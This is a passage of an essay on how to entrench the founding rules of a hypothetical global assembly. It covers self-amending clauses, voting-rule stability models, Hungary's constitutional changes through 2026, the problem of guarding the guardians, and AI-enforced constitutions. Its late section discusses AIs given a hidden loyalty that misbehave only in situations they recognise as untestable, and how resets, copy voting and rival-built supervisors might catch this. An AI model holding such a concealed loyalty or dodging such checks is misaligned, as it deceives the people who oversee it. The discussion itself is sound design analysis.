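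Legal opinion has also moved in the section's favour. In 2018 the government's own lawyer conceded before the Supreme Court that an act passed in breach of section 268 would have no effect. The court left the question open but remarked that the "pendulum" had swung towards enforcement. Oakley suggests that the section may even protect itself by implication, citing a 2005 British case about the Parliament Act 1911. That Act lets the House of Commons pass some laws without the House of Lords' consent, but not a law extending Parliament's life. In that case, Lord Nicholls thought the Commons could not use the Act to delete this exception and then use it again to extend Parliament's life, because the exception carried an implied bar on "achieving the same result by two steps rather than one".

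If every judge reasoned like Lord Nicholls, the shipowners' Tuesday vote would be void and the founders' omission would do no harm. But the founders can't be sure of getting such a judge, so they should protect the amendment rule explicitly, which takes only one sentence in the text.

Courts have enforced a doubly entrenched rule. A New South Wales law required a referendum to abolish the upper house of the state parliament or to repeal the law itself. When a later government tried to do both without a referendum, the Privy Council in London upheld the requirement in 1932. The requirement held partly because of this double protection and partly because the state parliament got its powers from a higher law made elsewhere, which judges could enforce against it. Oakley reports that the same was true in the other two well-known cases, from South Africa and Ceylon. An assembly that governs all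 of humanity would have no higher lawmaker to set its powers.

New Zealand has also shown that politicians who know how to entrench laws can be tempted to entrench ordinary party policy. In November 2022 the Green Party proposed that a future Parliament should need 60% of the House to privatise water services. Labour and the Greens together held more than 60% of the seats, and the House passed the clause under urgency. It removed the clause within weeks, after an outcry. Oakley argues that the episode established two conventions, that Parliament should entrench only the fundamentals of democracy and that the threshold should be 75%.

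The House's Standing Orders contain a more useful safeguard for the assembly. A proposal to entrench a provision must win the same share of votes that it would require for later changes to that provision. Under this rule, 51 delegates couldn't move their favourite policy into the 67-vote tier. Without it, every narrow majority would have a reason to entrench its policies before it lost the next vote.

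### Can a rule authorise its own replacement?

A doubly entrenched clause governs its own amendment, and the Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross thought that this was logically impossible. He gave the fullest version of his argument in *On Self-Reference and a Puzzle in Constitutional Law* (1969). Applied to the assembly, it goes like this:

1. Rule A is in force, and under it delegates can change the rules only with 67 votes.
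2. With 67 votes, the delegates replace rule A with rule B, under which they can change the rules only with 60 votes.
3. So rule B is in force.

The conclusion seems to follow from the first two steps, but it contradicts the first, since 67 and 60 can't both be the only sufficient number. The argument therefore can't be sound, and Ross concluded that rule B can't get its authority from rule A. He also thought that a rule referring to itself has no meaning, because anyone who tries to spell out what "this rule" refers to has to start again each time they reach those words.

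Ross's solution was an unwritten norm above the constitution. Roughly, people must obey the authority set up by the amendment clause until that authority names a successor, then obey the successor, and so on. Nobody could lawfully amend this norm. If he is right, the founders can't close the gap by writing a clause that covers itself. They would need another clause above it, and a third above that, until they reached a norm outside the text.

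The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart had answered an earlier version of the argument in *Self-Referring Laws* (1964). He pointed out that delegates never have to follow both rules at once, because rule A requires 67 votes only until they change it by that method, and rule B applies afterwards. Hart also saw nothing wrong with a law that refers to itself along with other things. A notice that reads only "obey this notice" is empty, but a clause that protects the ban, the delegates' seats and itself is not.

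The American philosopher Peter Suber examined this problem in *The Paradox of Self-Amendment* (1990). He thought the contradiction was real if a new law has to be deduced from an old one. But in his view, laws are valid because officials and citizens accept them, and people can accept a change in the amendment rule without first proving that it is consistent. Suber also invented Nomic, a game in which each move is a proposal to change the rules, including the rules for changing rules. People have played it for decades, and the contradiction doesn't seem to have prevented play.

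Hart's reply is enough for a drafter, who can write "until changed by this procedure" into the clause and ignore the contradiction. Changing an amendment rule by following it has also worked in practice. Ross's own country, Denmark, did so in 1953, lowering the required yes votes from 45% of all registered voters, which a 1939 proposal had just missed, to 40%.

The puzzle does matter for a different reason, which is that attempts to explain it lead outside the text. Ross's explanation relies on a norm that nobody wrote, and Suber's on what people accept. Similarly, Hart had argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that a legal system rests on its officials' shared practice of recognising certain things as law. A clause that covers itself leaves no gap for a careful reader to exploit, but the people who launch ships may still not treat it as binding.

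### Rules that the voters would keep

Even a well-drafted rule may not last if the voters under it want a different one and have the votes to adopt it. Barberà and Jackson modelled which rules survive such a challenge. In their model, voters will later choose between the status quo and a change, and for now voter *i* knows only the probability *pᵢ* of favouring the change. A voting rule is a number *s*, and the change passes if at least *s* voters back it. Each voter prefers the rule that gives them the best chance of being on the winning side.

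A rule *s* is self-stable if, for every other rule *s′*, fewer than *s* voters prefer *s′* to *s*, so no alternative has enough votes to replace it under its own procedure. A constitution in the model is a pair (*s*, *S*), where *s* is the rule for ordinary decisions and *S* is the rule for changing *s*. It is self-stable if, for every alternative to *s*, fewer than *S* voters prefer that alternative.

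If everybody has the same probability of favouring change, even one as low as 1%, they all prefer a simple majority to a higher threshold, because each of them is more likely to be in the larger group than in the smaller one. Voters disagree about the rule only when some are more likely to favour change than others.

One of the paper's examples has ten voters. Six are keen on change and will each favour it with probability 0.99, and four are cautious and will each favour it with probability 0.01. If exactly three people support the change, they are almost certainly all keen voters, so any one keen voter has a slightly less than even chance of being among them and would rather the change failed. If four people support it, the chance is about two in three, and a keen voter would rather it passed. The keen voters' favourite threshold is therefore four votes. If eight people support the change,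 they are almost certainly the six keen voters and two of the cautious ones, so any one cautious voter has a slightly better than even chance of being among them and would rather it passed. With seven supporters the chance is only about one in four, so the cautious voters' favourite threshold is eight.

Each voter also likes a rule less the further it is from their favourite in either direction, which makes it possible to test every threshold.

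| Votes needed | Who wants another rule | Can they get it under this rule? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | All ten want a higher number | Yes |
| 4 | The four cautious voters want a higher number | Yes, with exactly four votes |
| 5 or 6 | The six keen voters want a lower number, the cautious voters a higher one | Yes, the keen voters can |
| 7 | The same two groups | No, neither has seven votes |
| 8 | The six keen voters want a lower number | No |
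| 9 or 10 | All ten want a lower number | Yes |

Only thresholds of seven and eight votes out of ten are self-stable. A simple majority of six is not, because the six people who win an ordinary vote can also change the rule for winning. Using the same threshold for ordinary votes and for changing the rule is therefore fragile. In another of the paper's examples, with five voters, no single rule is self-stable. Two of the voters can raise the threshold from two to three, and the other three can then lower it back to two.

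Setting separate thresholds for ordinary decisions and for changing the voting rule solves the problem. If the ten voters decide ordinary matters by six votes but need seven to change that rule, the voters who want to change it are one vote short, and the simple majority rule stays in place. Barberà and Jackson prove that every society has at least one self-stable constitution. A simple majority for ordinary decisions, with unanimity required to change it, is always self-stable. Simple majority rule maximizes the sum of the voters' chances of being on the winning side, so for any other rule, at least one voter does not prefer it and can block the change.

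The common rule of a simple majority for ordinary decisions and two thirds for amendments can still fail. Suppose there are 16 voters, 11 keen and five cautious. Two thirds of 16 is just under 11, so the keen voters can lower the ordinary threshold whenever they like. The assembly has the same weakness. Its thresholds of 51 and 67 votes are safe as long as no 67 delegates expect to be on the same side most of the time.

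The model allows only two options at a time and assumes that voters form their opinions independently, which real delegates don't. It also assumes double entrenchment, since the same number *S* governs any change to *S*, as a footnote acknowledges. And a self-stable rule needn't be a good one. Barberà and Jackson say they are asking which constitutions can survive, not which are better. This is a serious limitation for a long reflection, because the rules that a captured assembly would never vote to replace are also self-stable.

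Whether 67 votes is high enough also depends on how inclined the delegates are to favour change, and that will alter over centuries. The pair of rules that works in every society requires unanimity to amend the ordinary rule, so any single delegate could block every repair to it. The founders therefore have to choose between a rule that stays stable whatever later delegates are like and one that those delegates can correct.

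### Refusing a good change for fear of the next one

Self-stability compares rules one step at a time, but people often consider what a change will lead to. In the example of the ten voters, suppose the threshold is six and the keen voters lower it to four, their favourite. Their chance of being on the winning side rises from about 95% to 99%. But the four cautious voters can now raise the threshold to eight on their own. The keen voters would then get their way about 1% of the time, and their six votes would be too few to change the threshold back. Keen voters who thought ahead would lower it only to five. That rule isn't self-stable, but it would last, because only the keen voters would have enough votes to change it and they would fear the result.

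Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin (2012) turned this reasoning into a general theory in *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs*. In their model, each arrangement determines both how well off people are and who has the power to choose the next arrangement. An arrangement can therefore last because the better alternatives are unstable. In one example, an elite rules through an absolute monarch, although both the elite and the middle class would be better off under a constitutional monarchy. But a constitutional monarchy would give the middle class enough power to move to full democracy, which the elite likes least. If the elite cares enough about the future, it keeps the absolute monarchy.

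The same thing could happen in the assembly. Suppose 70 delegates agree that 67 votes is too strict and that 60 would let them correct mistakes sooner. Sixty of them also want to exempt their ships from the ban. The other ten don't, and they can see that a threshold of 60 would let the sixty pass the exemption alone. The ten therefore vote against lowering the threshold, the proposal fails with only 60 votes, and the clumsy wording that all 70 want to correct stays in force.

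The founders can reduce this fear by giving the ban a separate threshold that stays the same when the others change. The ten could then vote to make other rules easier to repair without making it easier for the ships to leave. Entrenching a few rules very firmly makes delegates more willing to change the rest, which is one of the better arguments for doing it. But this depends on delegates believing that the ban's own clause will hold, and the record of real constitutions is discouraging on that point.

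### Hungary's four-fifths rule

When Hungary left communism in 1989, its parliament rewrote the 1949 constitution instead of adopting a new one, and described the result as temporary. Article 24(3) let two thirds of all members amend it. In 1995 a coalition of Socialists and liberals held 72% of the seats, enough to write a permanent constitution alone. As a sign of restraint, parliament added article 24(5), which required four fifths of all members to approve the detailed rules for making a new constitution. A parliamentary committee worked on a draft until 1998, without success.

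In 2010 Fidesz, led by Viktor Orbán, and its Christian Democratic allies won 263 of the 386 seats. They needed 258 votes (two-thirds) to amend the constitution and 309 (four-fifths) to settle how to write a new one, so they were 46 short of four-fifths. But the four-fifths requirement in article 24(5) didn't cover its own repeal, so the new majority abolished it by a two-thirds vote and then wrote its constitution. In I-CONnect's *Arato on Constitution Making in Hungary and the 4/5 Rule* (2011), the political theorist Andrew Arato argued that this may have been illegal as well as illegitimate. His objection resembles Lord Nicholls's point about doing in two steps what the law forbids in one, but it didn't change the result.

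A second sentence protecting article 24(5) would have given the opposition a veto over a new constitution, but a two-thirds majority could still have amended the rest of the old one. Kovács and Tóth, in *Hungary's Constitutional Transformation*, count ten changes to it within half a year of the election. The founders of the assembly should therefore apply the highest hurdle to any measure that would lift the ban, whether the delegates call it an amendment, a replacement or a temporary provision.

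*Continuity with Deficiencies* reports that the new Basic Law appeared in the official gazette on Easter Monday 2011 and took effect on 1 January 2012. There was no referendum. According to SUNICOP teaching slides on a University of Pécs website, two opposition parties had left the preparatory committee because of the planned limits on the Constitutional Court.

The winners then protected their policies with "cardinal laws", which take a two-thirds vote of the members present to change. This category already existed, but Fidesz used it several hundred times over the years. Some of these laws concerned elections and the courts, and others the sale of farmland, the central bank, and where people may display the national coat of arms. The Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, PACE, wrote that this might be an attempt by the majority to cement its values and policy preferences. A report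 by Molnár (2026) is more bluntly titled *Orbán meg akarta kötni a következő tíz kormány kezét* ("Orbán wanted to tie the hands of the next ten governments").

Under this arrangement, a party that won an ordinary majority would have to govern with its predecessor's laws on land and the central bank, which only a two-thirds majority could remove. New Zealand's matching rule would have allowed this in Hungary, because Fidesz held two thirds of the seats. The rule would only have stopped Fidesz from requiring a four-fifths majority of its successors.

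### What the parliament of 2026 has done

On 12 April 2026 a new party, Tisza, led by Péter Magyar, won 141 of the 199 seats. Sadurski (2026), in *Magyar's Constitutional Moment*, compares this with the 2022 election, when Fidesz won 67.8% of the seats with 54% of the votes. Tisza won about 70% of the seats with 54% of the votes. Both parties benefited from an electoral system that gives the winner a large bonus. Fidesz had shaped that system to favour itself, and under it Tisza won enough seats to undo sixteen years of Fidesz's work.

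Tisza began using them almost immediately. In June parliament limited prime ministers to eight years in office, counting years already served, which prevents Orbán from returning. OSW's *Nowelizacja Konstytucji Węgier* (2026), an analysis from a Warsaw research institute, calls it a symbolic first step. On 13 July parliament passed the seventeenth amendment to the Basic Law by 139 votes to 6, while Fidesz and its ally stayed away in protest. According to New Vision's *Hungary approves constitutional amendment allowing president's removal* (2026), the amendment limits members of parliament to 12 years and makes Constitutional Court judges retire at 70. It also allows parliament to remove the president, who was appointed under Orbán, if he refuses to sign a constitutional amendment.

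This last provision leaves the two-thirds threshold for amendments unchanged, but removes one of the few people who could delay an amendment that had met it. Tisza's legal chief, Márton Melléthei-Barna, promised that the constitution would be used only this once to end an office-holder's mandate, but Orbán's critics would hardly have accepted such a promise from Orbán.

The bill Tisza introduced in June also proposed to remove the two-thirds requirement from many cardinal laws. According to Molnár, the government wanted to keep it only for subjects essential to the stability of constitutional democracy, such as the right to vote, the president's status and the working of the Constitutional Court. Laws on the coat of arms, farmland, the central bank and the state audit office would again need only an ordinary majority. This is close to the test proposed above for the assembly, which protects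 what people need to find and repair a mistake and leaves other policy open. The change would also limit Tisza's own advantage, since a party with 141 seats gains little from letting smaller majorities change these laws.

Its haste was less reassuring. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2026), a human rights group, objected that restoring the rule of law requires broad public and expert consultation. In 2011 the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's panel of constitutional experts, had warned against rigid deadlines in its advice on Fidesz's constitution. The Committee quoted that advice and argued that it applied equally to the new government. Sadurski thinks Magyar has decided to "fight fire with fire" and that it is too early to tell whether this will be good for Hungarian democracy.

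The next stage looks more careful. In early December the government published a bill on how to prepare a new constitution. *Már lehet véleményezni az alkotmányozási folyamatról szóló jogszabályt* (Molnár, 2026) describes a 40-person body that would help with the drafting. The governing party would name 10 members, the opposition groups in parliament 6, and parties outside parliament 4. Civil organisations concerned with the rule of law would name 7, legal scholars and their institutions 10, and the bar association, the judges' council and the chief prosecutor one each. Citizens can comment on the bill until 15 January. Magyar expects the work to take about a year, and a referendum would follow.

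Tisza's nominees would be a quarter of the body, far less than its share of parliament. *Így készül az új alkotmány* (Gábor, 2026) reports that the political scientist Török sees self-restraint in the bill, but also points out that the body can't decide anything, because the government writes the final text. Voters could still reject that text. For now, the government could abandon its restraint with the votes it already has, just as whoever next won a two-thirds majority could abandon the four-fifths rule of 1995.

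Tisza's most promising plan is to change the electoral law. Mészáros (2026), in *Melléthei-Barna Márton szerint másfél-két éven belül elfogadnak egy új választási törvényt*, reports that the party wants a more proportional system that would make a two-thirds majority as unlikely as possible. If 54% of the votes gave a party about 54% of the seats, it could not change the constitution alone, and the two-thirds threshold would finally work as intended. Tisza would give up the kind of majority it used to carry out its reforms. It hasn't yet done so, and it may be less willing to pass the law before an election than it was to promise it in its first summer.

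### How far the text can go

New Zealand and Hungary had nearly the same flaw in their texts, but it mattered only in Hungary. New Zealand's parties had agreed on their rule unanimously and still expected to be in opposition at times. In Hungary, the coalition that had promised restraint was out of power when its promise became inconvenient. Two cases can't show that this difference was decisive, and New Zealand's rule also allowed changes by referendum. Still, a country with single entrenchment depends on its politicians' good behaviour.

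The founders of the assembly can remove this particular weakness in a few lines. The amendment clause should cover changes to itself and anything else with the same effect, including a new set of rules, a change in how delegates count votes, or a new power to dismiss whoever can hold up an amendment. It should also contain New Zealand's matching rule, so that no majority can require later ones to win more votes than it did. Because the clause covers itself, the founders don't need to write another to protect it.

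No wording can stop a faction that has the votes. The binomial calculation showed that a large bloc can defeat almost any threshold, and Hungary's electoral system produced such a bloc. Even the assembly's second ballot after ten years might not have stopped Fidesz. The party won two thirds of the seats again in 2014, with 45% of the votes under an electoral law it had written, and it still had two thirds in 2020. The rules for choosing delegates therefore need the same protection as the amendment clause.

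The text also relies on people to recognize it as binding. Somebody must count 66 votes and announce that the amendment has failed, as New Zealand's Speaker did when a majority of the House wanted the opposite. Whether guardians have good reasons to do this depends on their incentives, which no amendment clause can supply.

Using machines for enforcement would reduce this dependence on people, but the more enforcement the founders hand to machines, the more carefully they have to close the gaps in the written rules beforehand. A machine that follows the literal text would not apply Lord Nicholls's implied bar, so if the programmers of an automated fleet had copied the founders' careless clause, the fleet would let the shipowners through on Tuesday.

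## Deciding who interprets and enforces the rules

If an amendment to lift the ban gets 66 votes, somebody has to announce that it has failed, and somebody has to keep the ships on the ground. The founders could close a gap in the text by making the amendment clause cover itself, but no similar fix works for the people who interpret and enforce the rules. A shipbuilder could bribe an inspector, the supervisor who is supposed to catch her, and whoever checks the supervisor. This is the harder form of the regress of safeguards, the problem that whatever protects the rules needs protection in turn.

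The economist Leonid Hurwicz discussed how to make enforcers follow the rules in his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007). The title comes from the Roman poet Juvenal, who thought it useless to set guards over a wife because nobody could trust the guards. A character in Plato's *Republic* takes the opposite view, that it is absurd for a guardian to need a guard. Hurwicz thought that enforcement could work even if the guardians were as selfish as Juvenal feared, but only under certain conditions.

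### Guardians who watch one another

Economists often call an arrangement self-enforcing if nobody can gain by changing their behaviour while everybody else keeps theirs the same. Hurwicz objects that economists who call an arrangement self-enforcing usually compare only legal moves. Honest work may be an inspector's best legal option, but she will take a bribe if it pays better and nobody punishes her. He therefore distinguishes the game that lawmakers want people to play from the "true game", which includes illegal moves and their actual consequences. Enforcement succeeds if illegal moves are less attractive than legal ones in the true game.

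To show how the regress can stop, he imagines three guards. Guard 1 watches the treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 also watches guard 3. In the assembly, inspectors could watch the shipyards, auditors could watch the inspectors, judges could try corrupt auditors, and the inspectors could investigate bribes to judges. A shipbuilder who bribes only the inspectors still has to fear the auditors. If he bribes the auditors too, the auditors have to fear the judges, so he needs to bribe all three groups.

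Hurwicz's condition is that being watched must make a guard behave honestly. It won't if all three guards gain more from sharing a bribe than from reporting it. An honest guard then has nobody to report to and may only make herself a target. Hurwicz notes that a normally law-abiding person may not find it worthwhile to obey the law if everyone else is breaking it. The same circle of guards can therefore stay honest or become corrupt, depending on what each guard expects the others to do. Bandeira (2024) points out that a powerful leader can sway the enforcers of a constitution with threats as well as bribes. Threats seem the greater danger to a circle, because anyone who controls the guards' salaries or safety can coerce all of them at once.

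The founders can make this harder by having a different group choose each set of guards. Delegates might elect the inspectors, the member countries' highest courts might appoint the judges, and a lottery among qualified accountants might pick the auditors. A faction with 51 delegates would then control only the inspectors.

Hurwicz also thinks that some officials, whom he calls "intervenors", would never take a bribe and have enough power or standing to discourage others from doing so. He says they may be rare, but he gives an example that doesn't depend on them. Members of an agency took bribes and passed a share to their supervisors, who passed a share to their own supervisors. Higher judicial officials broke the ring with a sting operation, which advanced their careers and protected them from blame. Elections can have a similar effect, since voters who throw out a corrupt official give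 the next one a selfish reason to behave. In Hurwicz's terms, voters are the top-level guardians, and the regress ends with them.

### When the public is the last guardian

Voters can remove officials only while elections still take place. If officials cancel elections, the last check is a public that refuses to obey or takes up arms. *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast 1997) treats such resistance as a coordination problem. Officials respect the limits on their power when it is in their interest, which usually means that they expect citizens to resist a breach together. Citizens will do so only if they agree on what counts as a breach and each group expects the others to act.

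A later article, Weingast's *The Constitutional Dilemma of Economic Liberty* (2005), starts with the smallest possible case, one sovereign and two citizens. The assembly could face the same situation if the chief inspector began seizing satellites from a southern bloc of countries and left a northern bloc alone. Suppose a year under the rules is worth 8 to each bloc, a bloc that loses its satellites gets 2, and resisting lowers a bloc's result by 1. Resistance works only if both blocs resist. In the table, the South's result comes first.

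| | North resists | North stands aside |
|---|---|---|
| South resists | 7 and 7 | 1 and 8 |
| South submits | 2 and 7 | 2 and 8 |

The North does better by standing aside, whatever the South does. The South expects this and submits, since submitting gives it a payoff of 2 rather than 1, so the chief inspector keeps the satellites.

The result changes if the North might be robbed next. Suppose that once the North has stood aside, nobody expects a joint defence again, and each year the chief inspector robs one of the two blocs at random. The North then averages 5 a year instead of 8. Standing aside saves it 1 in the first year but loses it 3 in every later year, so it should join the South unless it cares very little about the future. But if the chief inspector promises to rob only the South, and the North believes him, the North loses nothing by standing aside, so a ruler can escape punishment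 by choosing the same victims every time.

*An Economic Analysis of Magna Carta* (Leeson and Suarez 2016) lists three conditions a constitution must meet for citizens to enforce it in this way. Its limits must be public and clear, both the ruler and the citizens who agreed to it must gain from it, and it must serve every group whose help a successful rebellion would need. King John ignored the charter of 1215 within 90 days. Leeson and Suarez find that this version did not meet the conditions, but that the reissued charter, which reached its final form in 1225, did. They warn that a ruler may prefer the risk of deposition to a promise that leaves him a ruler in name only. A clause that appeared only in 1215 illustrates this, because it let a committee of 25 barons seize the king's castles if he broke his word. If the assembly's auditors could take over the whole inspectorate at the first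 complaint, the inspectors would have a similar reason to fight.

In *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, Myerson (2008) argues that a leader gains by organising his supporters into a court that could bring him down, because they can then trust him to reward them.

The third condition is the most troubling for a long reflection. In 1201 John confirmed a charter that let England's small Jewish community hold land and move freely, but in 1290 Edward I expelled the Jews. Leeson and Suarez explain that the charter did not serve the other groups whose help a rebellion would have needed. Animals and people not yet born can't rebel. An armed public protects those who can fight and those the fighters care about, which leaves out many of those with the most to lose from a bad decision about the future.

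American history shows the model working and failing. In the 1790s the governing Federalists used their powers against their opponents so harshly that Madison and Jefferson thought the constitution had failed. Weingast, quoted on the economics website Econlib, says it survived partly because enough Federalist voters judged their own side's conduct illegitimate and voted President John Adams out in 1800. Mittal and Weingast (2013) conclude in *Self-Enforcing Constitutions* that American democracy was self-enforcing by about 1800, except on slavery. Citizens disagreed about what the constitution required on that issue, and the dispute ended in civil war.

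Self-interest may not be enough to explain the successes. *The Last English Civil War* argues that bargains between self-interested elites cannot account for the stability of England's settlement after the revolution of 1688. Koyama (2026), in *Political and Institutional Development in England*, uses data on about 750 members of the Restoration Parliament and credits the settlement to a solid coalition of elites with relatively settled views on the issues that had caused earlier crises. If that is right, a long reflection faces a difficulty, because it is meant to unsettle people's views. The founders can't expect the delegates' grandchildren to share their values, but they can try to define a breach in terms that people can check whatever their values, such as whether 67 delegates voted for an amendment.

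Resistance also comes too late to protect the ban on settlement. Leeson and Suarez observe that citizens can rarely threaten to leave a ruler who breaks his word. In the assembly, the rule-breakers themselves can leave, and a chief inspector who departs with the ships has nothing to fear from a rebellion on Earth.

### Judges who review amendments

People who agree on the rules still have to learn about a breach at the same time to resist it together. Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, argue that ordinary citizens can enforce rules without a central authority to impose penalties, by refusing to cooperate with offenders. For this to work, an institution with qualities such as clarity, openness and stability has to tell them what deserves punishment. A court can do this without commanding any soldiers. It can also rule on amendments, which matters because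 a faction with enough votes could change the rules instead of breaking them.

India's Supreme Court has used this power more boldly than most. The Indian constitution has no unamendable clause, but in *Kesavananda Bharati* (1973) seven of thirteen judges held that Parliament may not amend away the constitution's "basic structure". Indira Gandhi's government responded within days by passing over three judges from the majority and making a dissenter chief justice. In 1975 a lower court voided Gandhi's election for malpractice, and Parliament amended the constitution to bar courts from reviewing the prime minister's election. The Supreme Court struck down that provision, though it upheld her election because Parliament had also rewritten the election law retroactively. A 1976 amendment barred courts from questioning any amendment, and the Supreme Court struck down that bar in 1980.

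The doctrine survived a determined attack, but it did not stop the abuses of the emergency that Gandhi declared in 1975. In 1976, the same court ruled four to one that detainees could not ask a judge to review their detention. Gandhi's rule ended in 1977 because she called an election and lost.

Mexico's Supreme Court had much less success. In 2024 the governing coalition won about 54% of the votes for the lower house and over 70% of its seats, a bonus as large as Hungary's parties had received. In the Senate it was one vote short of two thirds, and an opposition senator supplied the missing vote. The resulting amendment replaced federal judges, including the Supreme Court's, with judges elected by the public. In November seven of the eleven justices wanted to strike down parts of it, but they needed eight. By then the coalition had passed another amendment that barred challenges to the content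 of amendments, much like the one India's judges had rejected. About 13% of voters took part in the first judicial elections, in June 2025.

India's judges had claimed their power before the worst confrontation, so lawyers and opposition parties already expected them to use it. The Mexican justices had no such established doctrine, and they faced a coalition that had just won a large victory. Two cases can't show which difference mattered most, but both fit Weingast's point that a limit holds when people expect others to defend it.

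A strong court can also block changes that have broad political support. Senior judges in India largely choose new judges themselves. In 2014 Parliament voted almost unanimously to give this power to a commission of judges, the law minister and two outside members, and more than half of the states ratified the change. The next year the Supreme Court struck it down four to one because it thought the commission threatened judicial independence. The judges may have been right about the danger, but they were ruling on their own power, and only a later bench could overrule them.

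If nine judges could strike down any of the assembly's amendments, a faction would need five judges to freeze the rules. Suppose judges serve for 18 years, one seat falls vacant every two years, and 51 delegates can fill it. A faction that wins the first of the two ballots needed to lift the ban could then appoint five judges before the second ballot ten years later. With 27-year terms and a vacancy every three years, it could appoint at most four in that time. Longer terms would also keep bad judges in office longer, so they would only be a partial solution.

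The founders could also limit what the judges decide. They could rule on whether 67 delegates voted, whether ten years had passed and which tier an amendment belonged to. If the judges thought an amendment would end free debate, they could send it back for one more vote after a delay, but they couldn't void it. Captured judges could still lie about the count or put an amendment in the wrong tier, but the delegates could easily tell.

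### A constitution that machines enforce

Hurwicz mentions a kind of enforcement that needs no human guardian. Some car parks have devices that slash the tyres of anyone who leaves by an unauthorised exit. Advanced AI might make it possible to enforce a whole constitution without human guardians.

Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes how a dominant military power could use AI to interpret and enforce a constitution. The power would train an AI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it. It would then let this AI run the country, or design every military and police robot to obey the constitution and refer unclear cases to the AI. It would store copies of the AI's neural weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, in many places so that no local disaster could destroy them all. Since working AIs might change as they learned, the power would sometimes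 reload the original to check that they still had the same goals. The essay compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the US Constitution means instead of relying on the Supreme Court.

*AGI and Lock-in* adds further precautions. The institution could wake several copies of the original, tell each one the facts in a different order, and let them discuss the case. It could reset AIs that do routine work to a well-tested state, and have other AIs supervise those that need long experience. It could also take majority votes among AIs with slightly different backgrounds. If each AI has a one in ten chance of misjudging a case and the errors are independent, the majority of eleven AIs will be wrong about three times in ten thousand.

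The case for expecting such an institution to last millions of years is that it would escape the invasions, succession crises and revolts that ended past regimes. AIs don't age, and an institution that uses them for all its essential work has no human staff who could desert it. A world government would have no foreign enemies unless it met aliens. Computer errors needn't accumulate, because the institution can store many copies of its data and repair any copy that differs from the rest.

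Natural disasters would still happen. Ord puts the existential risk from them at about 1 in 10,000 per century. At that rate, humanity would have only about a 37% chance of lasting a million years, so the argument holds only if machines are hardier than people. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that they would be. Large asteroids and volcanic eruptions threaten the whole world mainly because their dust blocks the Sun and kills plants, and AIs could run on nuclear power or stored energy.

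The argument depends on two large assumptions. The first is that people learn to align AI, meaning to make it reliably pursue the goals they intend. *AGI and Lock-in* treats this problem as unsolved but argues that solving a fairly easy version of it would be enough. The AIs would need only about human-level ability, and a dominant institution could use slow and expensive methods because it could ban competing systems. The second assumption is that the institution starts with uncontested military and economic power, then keeps others from building dangerous weapons or escaping into space.

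In the extreme case, the institution could assign an AI to watch each person. At the 2022 rental prices in *AGI and Lock-in*, enough computing power to match a human brain cost about $10 an hour, or roughly $88,000 a year per person. No society could have paid that, but the price of computation has been falling for decades, and the institution would probably need far less surveillance. Hacking might be its worst vulnerability and is the main uncertainty *AGI and Lock-in* names about threats to such an institution.

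*AGI and Lock-in* considers the arguments about preserving information and defending against outsiders solid, and the argument that the AIs' goals would stay stable less certain. It is most confident that a society could stay stable for millions of years if it remained on Earth, since it could avoid change by giving up growth and new technology. That is a low standard for stability, and a society that met it this way would be poorly suited to a long reflection.

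### What perfect enforcement does to correction

People who enforce rules sometimes reinterpret them. The Congress that proposed the Fourteenth Amendment, with its promise of equal protection, also funded segregated schools in Washington. In 1954 the Supreme Court ruled that the same promise forbids segregation in state schools. Copies of the amendment's original supporters might well have called that ruling a departure from what they meant. A copy of Madison would be an even worse judge on slavery, since he owned slaves.

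Some enforcers refuse to apply the rules. On the night of 9 November 1989, Harald Jäger, the officer in charge of a Berlin border crossing, let a growing crowd through without orders. A machine whose goal was to enforce East German law would have kept the gate shut. Refusal can just as easily defeat a good rule, and judges in several countries have nullified term limits by reinterpreting them. A machine would prevent both kinds of departure from the text.

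It would also carry out the amendment procedure honestly. An AI that controlled the police would not arrest deputies to change a vote count, as Hitler's government did in 1933. The assembly's machine could enforce the ban against everyone and still stop on the day a valid amendment repealed it.

Machine enforcement makes lawful correction more reliable and every other correction impossible, so the quality of the amendment procedure matters far more than it does under human enforcement. In the earlier example, a faction with 30 captured delegates could block practically every repair at the highest tier. If people enforce the faulty rule, and each year there is a 2% chance that they abandon it through revolt, reinterpretation or neglect, the rule has less than a 2% chance of lasting 200 years. If a machine enforces it, the rule lasts as long as the faction keeps its seats. The American convention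 of 1787 ignored the requirement of unanimity in the Articles of Confederation, and a machine enforcing the Articles would have stopped the new constitution from taking effect.

Drift is also hard to tell from moral progress. One warning sign in *AGI and Lock-in* is that the original AI, given a summary of what a more experienced version now wants, is confident that it breaks a rule the original never wanted broken. Many earlier moralists would have reacted to an abolitionist's views in the same way. An institution that feared drift enough could forbid the reasoning that led to it. *AGI and Lock-in* acknowledges that in the extreme this would halt progress in philosophy, which is the work the assembly exists to do. The founders could limit the problem by having the machine guard launch sites and vote counts, and giving it no say over what people discuss.

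A majority vote among copies of an AI won't correct an error they all share. If the original misunderstood the word "settlement" in training, all eleven copies will misjudge the same ship, and their agreement will look like strong evidence that they are right. Consulting the original won't help either, because it will make the same mistake.

Whoever trains the AI might also give it a hidden loyalty, so that it favours one faction while appearing neutral. The stored original would have the same bias as the working copies. Testing or tools for reading the AI's internal workings might expose the bias, but *AGI and Lock-in* accepts that some situations are too expensive or difficult to simulate, and that an AI could behave badly only when it recognised one of them. It suggests supervising the AI whenever something unprecedented happens. That helps only if the supervisors don't share the loyalty,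 so rival groups should build the supervising systems separately and by different methods.

Countries could also sign treaties that machines enforce. Forethought thinks both sides would probably want some treaties like this, though not necessarily permanent ones, because they would avoid the costs of war. But if changing such a treaty requires both countries' consent, either one can block the correction of a mistake. Automated enforcement is safest for promises that would do little harm if they turned out to be wrong, so it suits a ban on building a particular weapon better than a division of the galaxy.

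*AGI and Lock-in* also mentions that the AIs themselves might be able to suffer, in which case constantly testing and resetting them could do enormous harm. Delegates might conclude after a century of debate that AIs matter morally, and then find that the system protecting their debates had been mistreating AIs the whole time.

### Combining the guardians

| Guardian | How a faction captures it | How people correct its mistakes |
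|---|---|---|
| Court | It appoints or intimidates a majority of the judges | Later judges overrule earlier ones |
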